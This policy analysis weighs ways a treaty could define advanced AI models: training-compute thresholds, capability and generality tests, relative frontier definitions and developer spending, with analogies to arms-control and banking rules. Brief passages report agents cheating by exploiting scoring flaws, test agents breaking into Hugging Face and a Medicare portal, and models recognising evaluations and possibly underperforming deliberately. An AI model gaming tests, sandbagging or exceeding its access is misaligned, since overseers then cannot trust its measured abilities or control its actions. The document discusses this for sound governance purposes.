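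The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP, if the yearly gain stayed constant.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

At a threefold gain, a model barely above the EU's threshold would match one that had only just reached California's two years earlier. At a sixfold gain, the later model would be well below both thresholds. Scher's lowest estimate would put it close to the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, alongside many systems that nobody considers advanced.

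In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. V3's main training run had used only about a third of the EU's compute threshold, so the Commission could not have relied on the presumption for R1 unless later training had added a great deal of compute.

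Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep covering models with a dangerous ability as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, they would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP within three years. The European Commission describes a language model that took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and 370,000 chip-hours to train, which would cost $740,000 if renting a chip costs $2 an hour. A threshold this low would cover many companies and some universities, so it would no longer exempt small developers.

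### Compute spent while the model is running

A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer, or tries many answers and chooses the best. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in one setting and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much compute. The model's training compute was the same both times.

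The EU counts only compute used to improve a model before its release. California counts compute used for training and for later changes to the model. Lenhart and colleagues think it is unclear whether California's total also includes the growing amount of compute that models use to reason when answering questions. The wording suggests that it does not, since answering a question does not change the model's parameters.

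Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not reliably identify dangerous models. A popular but weak chatbot might use an enormous amount across millions of short conversations, while a criminal group could concentrate a much smaller amount on a single attack. The relevant quantity is the compute a model uses for one task, which the developer may not control if it has published the weights. A training compute threshold can still show which models deserve attention, but follow-up tests need to measure what each model does when given much more time to work.

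### Distillation and later training

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to improve six smaller open-weight models.

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes a trillion tokens of training material. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this requires 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer then uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, which include this material and other text.

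The European Commission would count the compute used to write the material if it was not public, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. The smaller model's total is therefore 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. If the rule also counted the larger model's training, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

Counting the compute behind model-generated text would cause a different problem, because a small company that trained on ordinary web pages could become responsible for part of another company's compute. The internet already contains a great deal of this text, and the Commission notes that it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a narrower approach and covered distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5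 million. The definitions in California and Illinois have no such clause.

The law also has to address cases where one company continues another's training. Suppose company A publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B improves it with another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model in California. But the state defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Company B could argue that it used far less, and company A's model never reached the threshold, so possibly neither company has any duties.

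In the EU, company A's model is well above the threshold for systemic risk. Under a separate test described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, company B also becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, and company B used less than that, so it does not become a provider.

The result changes if company B could not be expected to know or estimate company A's figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the test then uses a third of the general threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B used six times that amount, so it would probably become a provider. Its duties could therefore depend on whether company A had published its figure.

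### Figures that outsiders cannot check

Many leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from hardware, running time and model size. These estimates can differ widely when a company keeps all three secret. In September 2025, Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

The EU's notification gives officials a better source, because developers must report their estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. The Commission has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the public may never see the compute figures. California requires developers to publish the release date, languages and intended uses of each frontier model, among other things, but not its training compute. A company that decided its model was just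 below 10^26 would not have to publish anything that let outsiders check.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for an international threshold than for a national one, even if both use the same number. A domestic regulator can at least demand records, while a treaty would face the verification problem described earlier.

### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered many of these objections in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by limiting the threshold's role. They argued that compute was the best available measure for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, because it is related to ability, easy to quantify, known early and verifiable by outsiders. They proposed that crossing the threshold should lead to notification, tests and risk assessments, and that regulators should then choose safety measures based on those results, not on compute alone.

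In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted" and likely to fail. She argued that the link between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also noted that no model in public use had yet reached the American order's 10^26 threshold, so the rule addressed imagined future dangers before the harms of existing models.

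Part of Hooker's evidence was that newer small models often beat older large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and came out the year before. The two models differed less in compute than in size, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The example still supports Hooker's point about compute, but less strongly than the parameter counts alone would.

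The two papers reach different conclusions but agree on several points. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators should update thresholds and add other measures. Hooker recommended, among other things, thresholds that change as the field develops and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. The papers disagree mainly about whether compute, despite its flaws, is good enough to use as an initial filter.

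How serious Hooker's criticism is depends on what a law does with the models its threshold misclassifies. The EU can exempt a weak model above the threshold and designate a dangerous one below it, so its threshold works much like Heim and Koessler's filter if the Commission has the staff and information to find the exceptions. The American state laws have no comparable procedure for individual models. California's Department of Technology instead reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature, which Lenhart and colleagues consider critical because such thresholds quickly become outdated. Hooker's criticism is therefore more serious for the American laws, although they are also less demanding of developers than the EU's.

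### How many models are above each threshold

When the EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, few models had reached it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above the threshold.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how these numbers would grow in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025):

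| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 |

The first two ranges are 90% intervals, and the third gives the median forecasts for each year. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models above each fixed threshold to rise every year. The forecast depends on continued growth in AI spending. Because one developer may release several large models in a year, the number of firms that a regulator has to supervise could grow much more slowly than the number of models.

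The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Which reason is stronger depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to cover the few most advanced models at any time, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If it is meant to keep a particular ability under supervision, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less training compute to reach that ability, so a single compute threshold cannot serve both purposes.

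A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload steady, but older models could fall below it while still dangerous, a drawback Maas found in other relative definitions. Also, if the developer kept the size of that run secret, other companies could no longer work out for themselves whether the rule applied to them.

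## Defining advanced models by capability, generality or developer

A treaty could define advanced models by how many kinds of task they can do, how well they do them, or who developed them, rather than by the number of operations used in training. Capability tests are closer than compute to what lawmakers worry about, but their results depend much more on the method of measurement.

### Counting tasks

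While the EU was drafting its AI Act, *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) suggested defining these systems by the range of tasks they can do. A system would qualify if it could do, or be adapted to do, various distinct tasks, including some it had not been specifically trained for.

Which models this definition covers depends on what counts as a distinct task. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked for task lists that regulators could use. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 tasks and another of about 300 broader activities. The longer list treats recommending an economic policy and advising on one as separate tasks. If a treaty covered any model that could do ten tasks, a program that only gave policy advice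 might qualify under the longer list but not under the shorter one.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that the number of uses a system has depends on how we describe them. A language model has one use if we call it "next-token prediction" but many if we list what people do with the model. An encryption program might also look general by the second method, because so many products contain one. The paper instead defines generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, but acknowledges that this is still not fully rigorous.

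Uuk and his coauthors also considered three tests that do not rely on a count alone:

- **Performance:** how well the system does the tasks. A basic autocomplete program could in theory write a long report, but a bad one.
- **Adaptability:** how easily the system learns a new task. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, ran on GPT-3, and its players found prompts that made it do much more than tell stories.
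- **Emergence:** whether the system gains abilities that nobody trained it for as it grows. Developers may not discover these until long after release, so this test cannot tell them in advance whether a rule applies.

Vague wording burdens ordinary companies. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey of European start-ups about an early EU draft, in which 45% thought their systems were general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. A treaty on the most dangerous models would fail if nearly half of all AI start-ups needed legal advice to know whether it covered them.

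### Testing for generality

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published a collection of outside studies on how to measure the properties that the AI Act refers to. One of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), replaces the list of tasks with a list of mental abilities. Burden and colleagues started with 14 and kept the four they thought most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

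The method uses more than 16,000 test questions. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability. To score a model on reasoning, an evaluator excludes the questions that demand more of another ability than of reasoning, then finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. The evaluator repeats this for the other abilities and combines the results.

Burden and colleagues want to define the levels by how many people could answer the questions, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. The top of this scale is hard to check, because finding one person who can answer a level 5 question might take 100,000 volunteers. Evaluators would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

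The study did not choose a cut-off for general-purpose models, but it tried several on existing ones:

| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 3.5? | At 4.0? | At 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
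| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a cutoff score of 4.0, one of the small models that DeepSeek improved by distillation counts as general-purpose, but Llama 3.1 405B does not, even though it was trained with almost four times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This is probably because DeepSeek's training taught the smaller model to reason step by step, which helps a great deal on these questions. The score therefore seems to measure skill in a few areas more than the range of things a model can do.

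Burden and his coauthors say that a cut-off of 4.0 matches expert intuition because it includes models such as GPT-4o, but their own average for GPT-4o is 3.90. A law that used this cut-off would therefore not cover GPT-4o. They recommend reviewing any cut-off regularly and publishing the reasons for it.

### Scoring general capability

Other measures assess a model's overall ability without determining whether it is general-purpose. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the same psychological theory of human abilities as the EU study. It divides ability into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, mathematics, memory, vision and hearing. A score of 100% means the model matches a well-educated adult.

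*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports AGI scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Vision rose from 0 to 40 out of 100 and hearing from 0 to 60, which together added ten points, about a third of the improvement. These skills count toward matching a human adult, but a model can help someone break into a computer network without them.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also objects to a simple average, because high scores in some areas can hide the absence of an ability. A model with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth would average 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero. GPT-5 had no measurable ability to store new long-term memories, so its geometric mean would also have been zero. A treaty that used this stricter formula would have exempted GPT-5, even though its lack of long-term memory did not make it safer.

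In the EU study, the formula made little difference. OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33 by the simple method and 5.19 by the strictest. Burden and his coauthors had chosen four areas in which language models tend to be about equally good, whereas Hendrycks's ten areas include some in which models are very weak. The choice of areas can therefore matter as much as the cut-off.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine five-level scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and the control of robots. The top level roughly matches human ability, and the OECD placed the leading systems of late 2024 mostly at levels 2 and 3. Experts assign the levels by judging the published evidence. This works well for advising education ministries, but a developer facing a fine would want to know which experts had decided and how. Treaty drafters would also have to decide how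 many of the nine scales a model must score highly on to count as advanced.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is more mechanical. It estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero. Epoch set GPT-5 at 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and measures everything else against these. Epoch estimates the scores again when it adds benchmarks, so a model's score can change slightly even when the model hasn't changed. If a treaty used the index, a private research group would also decide which models the law covered, unless the treaty's own staff took over the calculation.

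All three measures are of little use for the narrow biological tools discussed earlier, because a program that designs proteins might score close to zero on all of them.

Some companies have tried to define general ability by its economic value. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognise AGI only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check this fairly easily, but regulators would have to wait until a model had already made large profits. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* points out that a test based on economic value would rank Aladdin, the trading system of the investment firm BlackRock, as more general than any language model.

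### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and most leading developers now define these thresholds by specific capabilities. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The higher "Critical" level covers models that would introduce entirely new ways to cause severe harm.

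A threshold like this could also cover a narrow tool if the test suited that tool. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a model helps beginners, but a protein design program is more likely to help experts, so a treaty would need a separate test for such programs.

Developers can also change their own thresholds. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading companies have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules and so has a reason to describe the record harshly, but the claim has some support. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A treaty could set the thresholds instead of leaving them to the companies.

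If a law applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability, a developer can avoid the law by not testing for that ability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) call this a perverse incentive that they think would be especially damaging because the public relies on large developers for most of what it knows about these risks. They add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

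A treaty could remove this incentive by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and requiring tests of every model above the threshold. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a Joint Research Centre study also in the EU collection, proposes combining capability tests with tests of how safely the model behaves. The safety tests are still in development, according to the study.

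### How test conditions change the result

Two measurements from 2026 show how much a score can depend on choices that a treaty might leave open.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. The model plays through a harness, which is the software that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model:

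| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | Its hidden reasoning, plus a compressed record of long conversations |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the test | $26,000 | $19,000 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting switched off, 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. A treaty that applied to models scoring at least 80% would therefore cover Astra if it were tested in the adapter but not in the standard harness.

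The summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure, 99.9%. Many news reports then compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol had used the standard harness. TNW admits making this mistake in its own coverage. Government officials comparing models from two countries could easily do the same.

Using the same harness for every model is fairer for comparing developers, but the higher score is more relevant to deciding whether a model could be dangerous, since a criminal would use whatever software worked best. Even that score is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability, because someone may later write a better harness.

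The other case concerns cheating. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2026 METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

An agent can cheat by, for example, exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Counting such a run as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the run out also skews the results if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks.

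The highest of METR's figures is about 25 times the lowest, so it would be unclear whether this model exceeded a treaty limit of 40 hours. METR also cautions that estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain, and two of the three figures are well beyond that. Cheating might itself justify supervision, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, but a time horizon does not measure cheating.

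A treaty that used capability tests would therefore have to specify the harness, the tools, the time and money allowed for each task, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. Burden and his coauthors recommend much of this for the EU. They also recommend rewording questions and slightly changing their format to check that a model has not memorised the answers.

Fixed conditions do not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UN's Scientific Panel has warned about this, and *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test does not mean that a model will underperform in it, but a model would need to recognise the test before it could deliberately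 hide an ability.

Because of these problems, a high score is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor harness, had too little time or failed deliberately. A treaty can reasonably use a high score to bring a model under its rules, but it should be much more cautious about exempting a model because of a low one.

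### Matching the most capable models

The EU's AI Act and the Seoul commitments both use relative definitions, which cover models that "match or exceed" the best ones. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) tried to turn the EU's definition into a calculation in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*.

They took the results of more than 30 models on four public tests and used a statistical method to find the combination of scores that best separates strong models from weak ones. Each test has its own weight:

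| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To score a model, an evaluator writes each result as a fraction (70% is 0.70), multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. A regulator then picks a reference model on the border of the category. Hobbhahn and his coauthors used GPT-4o as an example, which put the threshold at 0.99.

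Suppose a model gets 70% for knowledge, 50% for science, 50% for mathematics and 90% for programming. Its score is 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.14, which is above the threshold. If its developer lowered its science result by five points, the score would fall to about 0.97 and the model would be exempt.

To save money, the proposal would exempt any model that scored below 65% on the knowledge test, without running the other tests. That is sensible for weak models, but a dishonest developer would only have to make its model fail that one test to get it exempted.

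Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers will think less of a model with low scores. They would also forbid training on the test questions and replace the developer's result with the regulator's if the regulator got a much better one with the same methods. Reputation probably helps with public tests of mathematics and programming, but it does not help with tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is good publicity, or with models that the developer uses only internally.

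They recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months. Older models would then fall out of the category, as Maas warned of other relative definitions. A scale like Epoch's shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a rule covers every model within ten points of the best, and the best score rises by 15 points a year:

| Time since release | Best model | Unchanged model | Gap | Covered? |
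|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 150 | 150 | 0 | Yes |
| Six months | 157.5 | 150 | 7.5 | Yes |
| One year | 165 | 150 | 15 | No |
| Two years | 180 | 150 | 30 | No |

The model leaves the category after eight months. If the rule required it to match the best model, it would leave as soon as a better one appeared.

Dropping the older model is reasonable if the world has adapted to it, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws it could find. It is much less reasonable if the model can help make a biological weapon, since that risk does not shrink when another company releases a stronger model. A relative rule suits risks that nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear in the newest models. Once regulators know about a dangerous ability, a fixed threshold protects people better.

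A relative rule also requires the regulator to know how good the best models are, including unreleased ones. If a developer kept its strongest model secret, the measured frontier would be too low and the rule would cover more of its rivals' models than it should.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, defines frontier AI in relative terms, as models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents and robots built on them. The definition involves no calculation, and the paper deliberately sets no fixed threshold for training compute or the number of parameters.

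Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions. A much larger group of contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. The text suggests that Chinese companies and some European specialists can accept a definition that includes narrow systems, as governments did at Bletchley, though it does not represent any country's position.

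The definition would plausibly cover the best protein design tools, which most compute thresholds miss, but it would be difficult to enforce. Every specialised field has a leading model, including fields such as weather forecasting where the leading model is not dangerous. The text narrows the definition by referring to major risks that are hard to anticipate, but it gives no test for them. It also makes the boundary depend on a model's tools, permissions and surroundings, so a model could become frontier AI because a customer gave it access to a bank's computers. That is realistic, but a developer would find it almost impossible to know its duties before release.

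All capability definitions need skilled evaluators. The World Internet Conference surveyed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in laws and institutions than in evaluation and verification. Many treaty members would have to rely on tests run by the United States, China or the developers.

### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, whatever the properties of each model. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment is about American law, but their idea could also work in a treaty. They compare AI developers with banks. American law approves drugs one by one because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It supervises many financial firms as a whole because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Stauffacher's comparison with banking also supports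 regulating developers, although his own threshold applies to models.

Some risks have little to do with any single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a company's security systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models can also be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some. A rule that applied to each model separately could miss the danger of a developer using both.

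Regulating the developer also avoids disputes over when a modified model counts as a new one. Such disputes are likely under a duty to report on each new model, because companies constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or using. That would include agents in internal tests, such as the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

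The sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The American state laws add a revenue test to a compute threshold, but spending is a better guide to danger than revenue, because a laboratory can build a powerful model before it has sold anything. The sample law still has a problem of definition, because it counts only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as people. A drug company that spent $2 billion on biological design tools would therefore probably be exempt.

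A company could try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. This is convincing within one country, but if the subsidiaries were in four countries with different accounting rules, each regulator would need the others' records.

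They are more worried about dangerous models from smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer. DeepSeek, for example, put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It does not publish its total spending, but a developer could plausibly produce a model of that standard for much less than $1 billion a year. Lower wages or subsidised electricity would also let a developer in one country do more with the same budget than a rival in another.

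State laboratories are a different problem, because they may have no accounts that an outsider can read. A defence ministry can hide the cost of chips in a larger budget, use electricity it does not pay for and borrow staff from universities. The government would also be checking itself. International inspectors regularly visit state-owned nuclear plants, where they can measure the uranium, but they would learn little from a secret budget. Several proposals leave out military AI, which would exempt many of these laboratories anyway.

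An open collaboration may have no single developer. More than 1,000 researchers helped create BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022 and trained on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM was far from the frontier, but suppose a similar group built a stronger model with $1.2 billion of donated computing time, and no donor gave more than $100 million. No participant would cross the threshold, and the group might not be a legal entity. A treaty could put the duties on whoever supplied the computers, but this would not work if thousands of volunteers each supplied a little.

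Rules could also select developers by how many people use their models. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that recommends adding user numbers as a sign of risk under the EU's AI Act. User numbers are useful for harms that grow with popularity, such as the spread of false information, but an experimental agent that escaped before release would have no users to count.

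The options fail in different ways, which matters for a treaty that might combine them:

| Option | Precision | Durability | Verifiability | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, once drafters settle what to count | Low, because efficiency improves | Fair, with access to company records | Moderate, through distillation or stopping just below the limit |
| Number of tasks | Low, because nobody agrees what a task is | Fair, if someone updates the list | Fair | Easy, by describing the tasks differently |
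| Tested generality | Medium, and sensitive to the cut-off | Fair, with new tests | Good, if outsiders can run the model | Moderate, by underperforming |
| General capability score | High, if the treaty fixes the test conditions | Low, as models reach the top of each test | Good, if outsiders can run the model | Moderate, by underperforming |
| Dangerous capability | Medium, depending on the test | High, because the harm stays the same | Difficult, because a low score proves little | Easy, if developers may choose not to test |
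| Match with the best models | Low without a reference model | Stays current, but drops older dangerous models | Difficult, because the best models may be secret | Moderate, by underperforming |
| Developer's spending | High for companies | Fairly high | Good for audited companies, poor for state laboratories | Moderate for companies, easy for loose collaborations |

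## Writing a definition for an international instrument

A treaty's definition could combine compute, capability and generality so that each measure covers some of what the others miss. Drafters of other international rules have also had to define things that keep changing, and they used numbers, lists and expert judgement in different ways.

### Chemicals, missiles and banks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, defines chemical weapons first by their purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine to treat water, even though the same chemical would be a weapon if intended for artillery shells. Separate lists, called schedules, name the chemicals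 that states must declare and allow inspectors to check.

The schedules can lag behind new poisons, which the general rule covers at once. In 2018 attackers in England used a Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that was on no schedule, to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The attack still broke the general rule, but states had no specific duty to declare Novichoks. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to the strictest schedule in October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). CBW Events (2019) reported that objections from Russia and Burundi sent this proposal and a rival Russian one to the full conference of member states. Russia dropped its objections after the others accepted the additions it had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned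 Chemicals*. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020 (Costanzi Research), almost 20 months after the first proposal.

A 20-month delay would matter more for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about sixfold in that time. Purpose is also a less useful criterion for AI. Tonnes of nerve agent in a factory have no peaceful explanation, but a general-purpose model has the same weights whether its next user wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

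The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, have agreed on a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The founders chose these figures in 1987 because a simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres was roughly the shortest range with strategic importance. The rule depends on what a missile could do, so it also covers one that carries 600 kilograms for 250 kilometres if the same missile could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

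Manufacturers have designed missiles to fall just below the range and payload thresholds. Russia, for example, advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The thresholds have still lasted for decades because range and payload are fairly direct measures of the danger a missile poses. Training compute is a less direct measure of danger, and the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, whereas a missile's range does not keep growing with the same engine and fuel.

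The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by adjustment, which binds all of them, including any that voted against it. If they try and fail to reach consensus, an adjustment needs two-thirds of those voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

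This procedure would suit a compute threshold better than negotiating a new treaty every few years. But parties to the Protocol have mostly wanted to move their limits in one direction, while states might disagree about whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas a developer has no obvious substitute for its best model.

Rules for banks come closest to a combined definition. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other banks, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. The score is roughly a bank's average share of the total for a worldwide sample, with one point for each hundredth of a percentage point. A bank with shares of 2%, 1%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% averages 1.5%, or 150 points,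 which is above the cut-off of 130. In exceptional cases, supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off.

Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, but some banks still shrink their balance sheets just before the year-end measurement, so in 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year. A similar correction would be harder for an AI model that underperforms every time it recognises a test. The scores are also relative, so a bank's score can fall because other banks grow. That may be reasonable for banks, because one bank's failure matters less in a larger system, but a relative score for AI could exempt older models that are still dangerous.

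### Draft treaties on AI

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed banning models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. The ban would also cover possession and use, for both civilian and military models, so states would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on sale. At the price implied by the European Commission's training example, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,100. The lower tier's rules would apply to users as well as developers, so a shop with a small chatbot might have to show that it had suitable safeguards.

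The draft also shows how a technical definition can go wrong. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training in shorter number formats, so the cap, read literally, would barely apply to that training. MIRI's later draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield and two coauthors, proposes a conditional treaty that does not set a compute threshold itself. They found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in other proposals. Their treaty would let national AI safety institutes set the figure, decide how to calculate it and add other measures. This avoids fixing a number that could become outdated, but governments would have to sign before they knew which models the treaty covered. The treaty would ideally include military models and, unlike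 several other proposals, would not exempt an international research laboratory.

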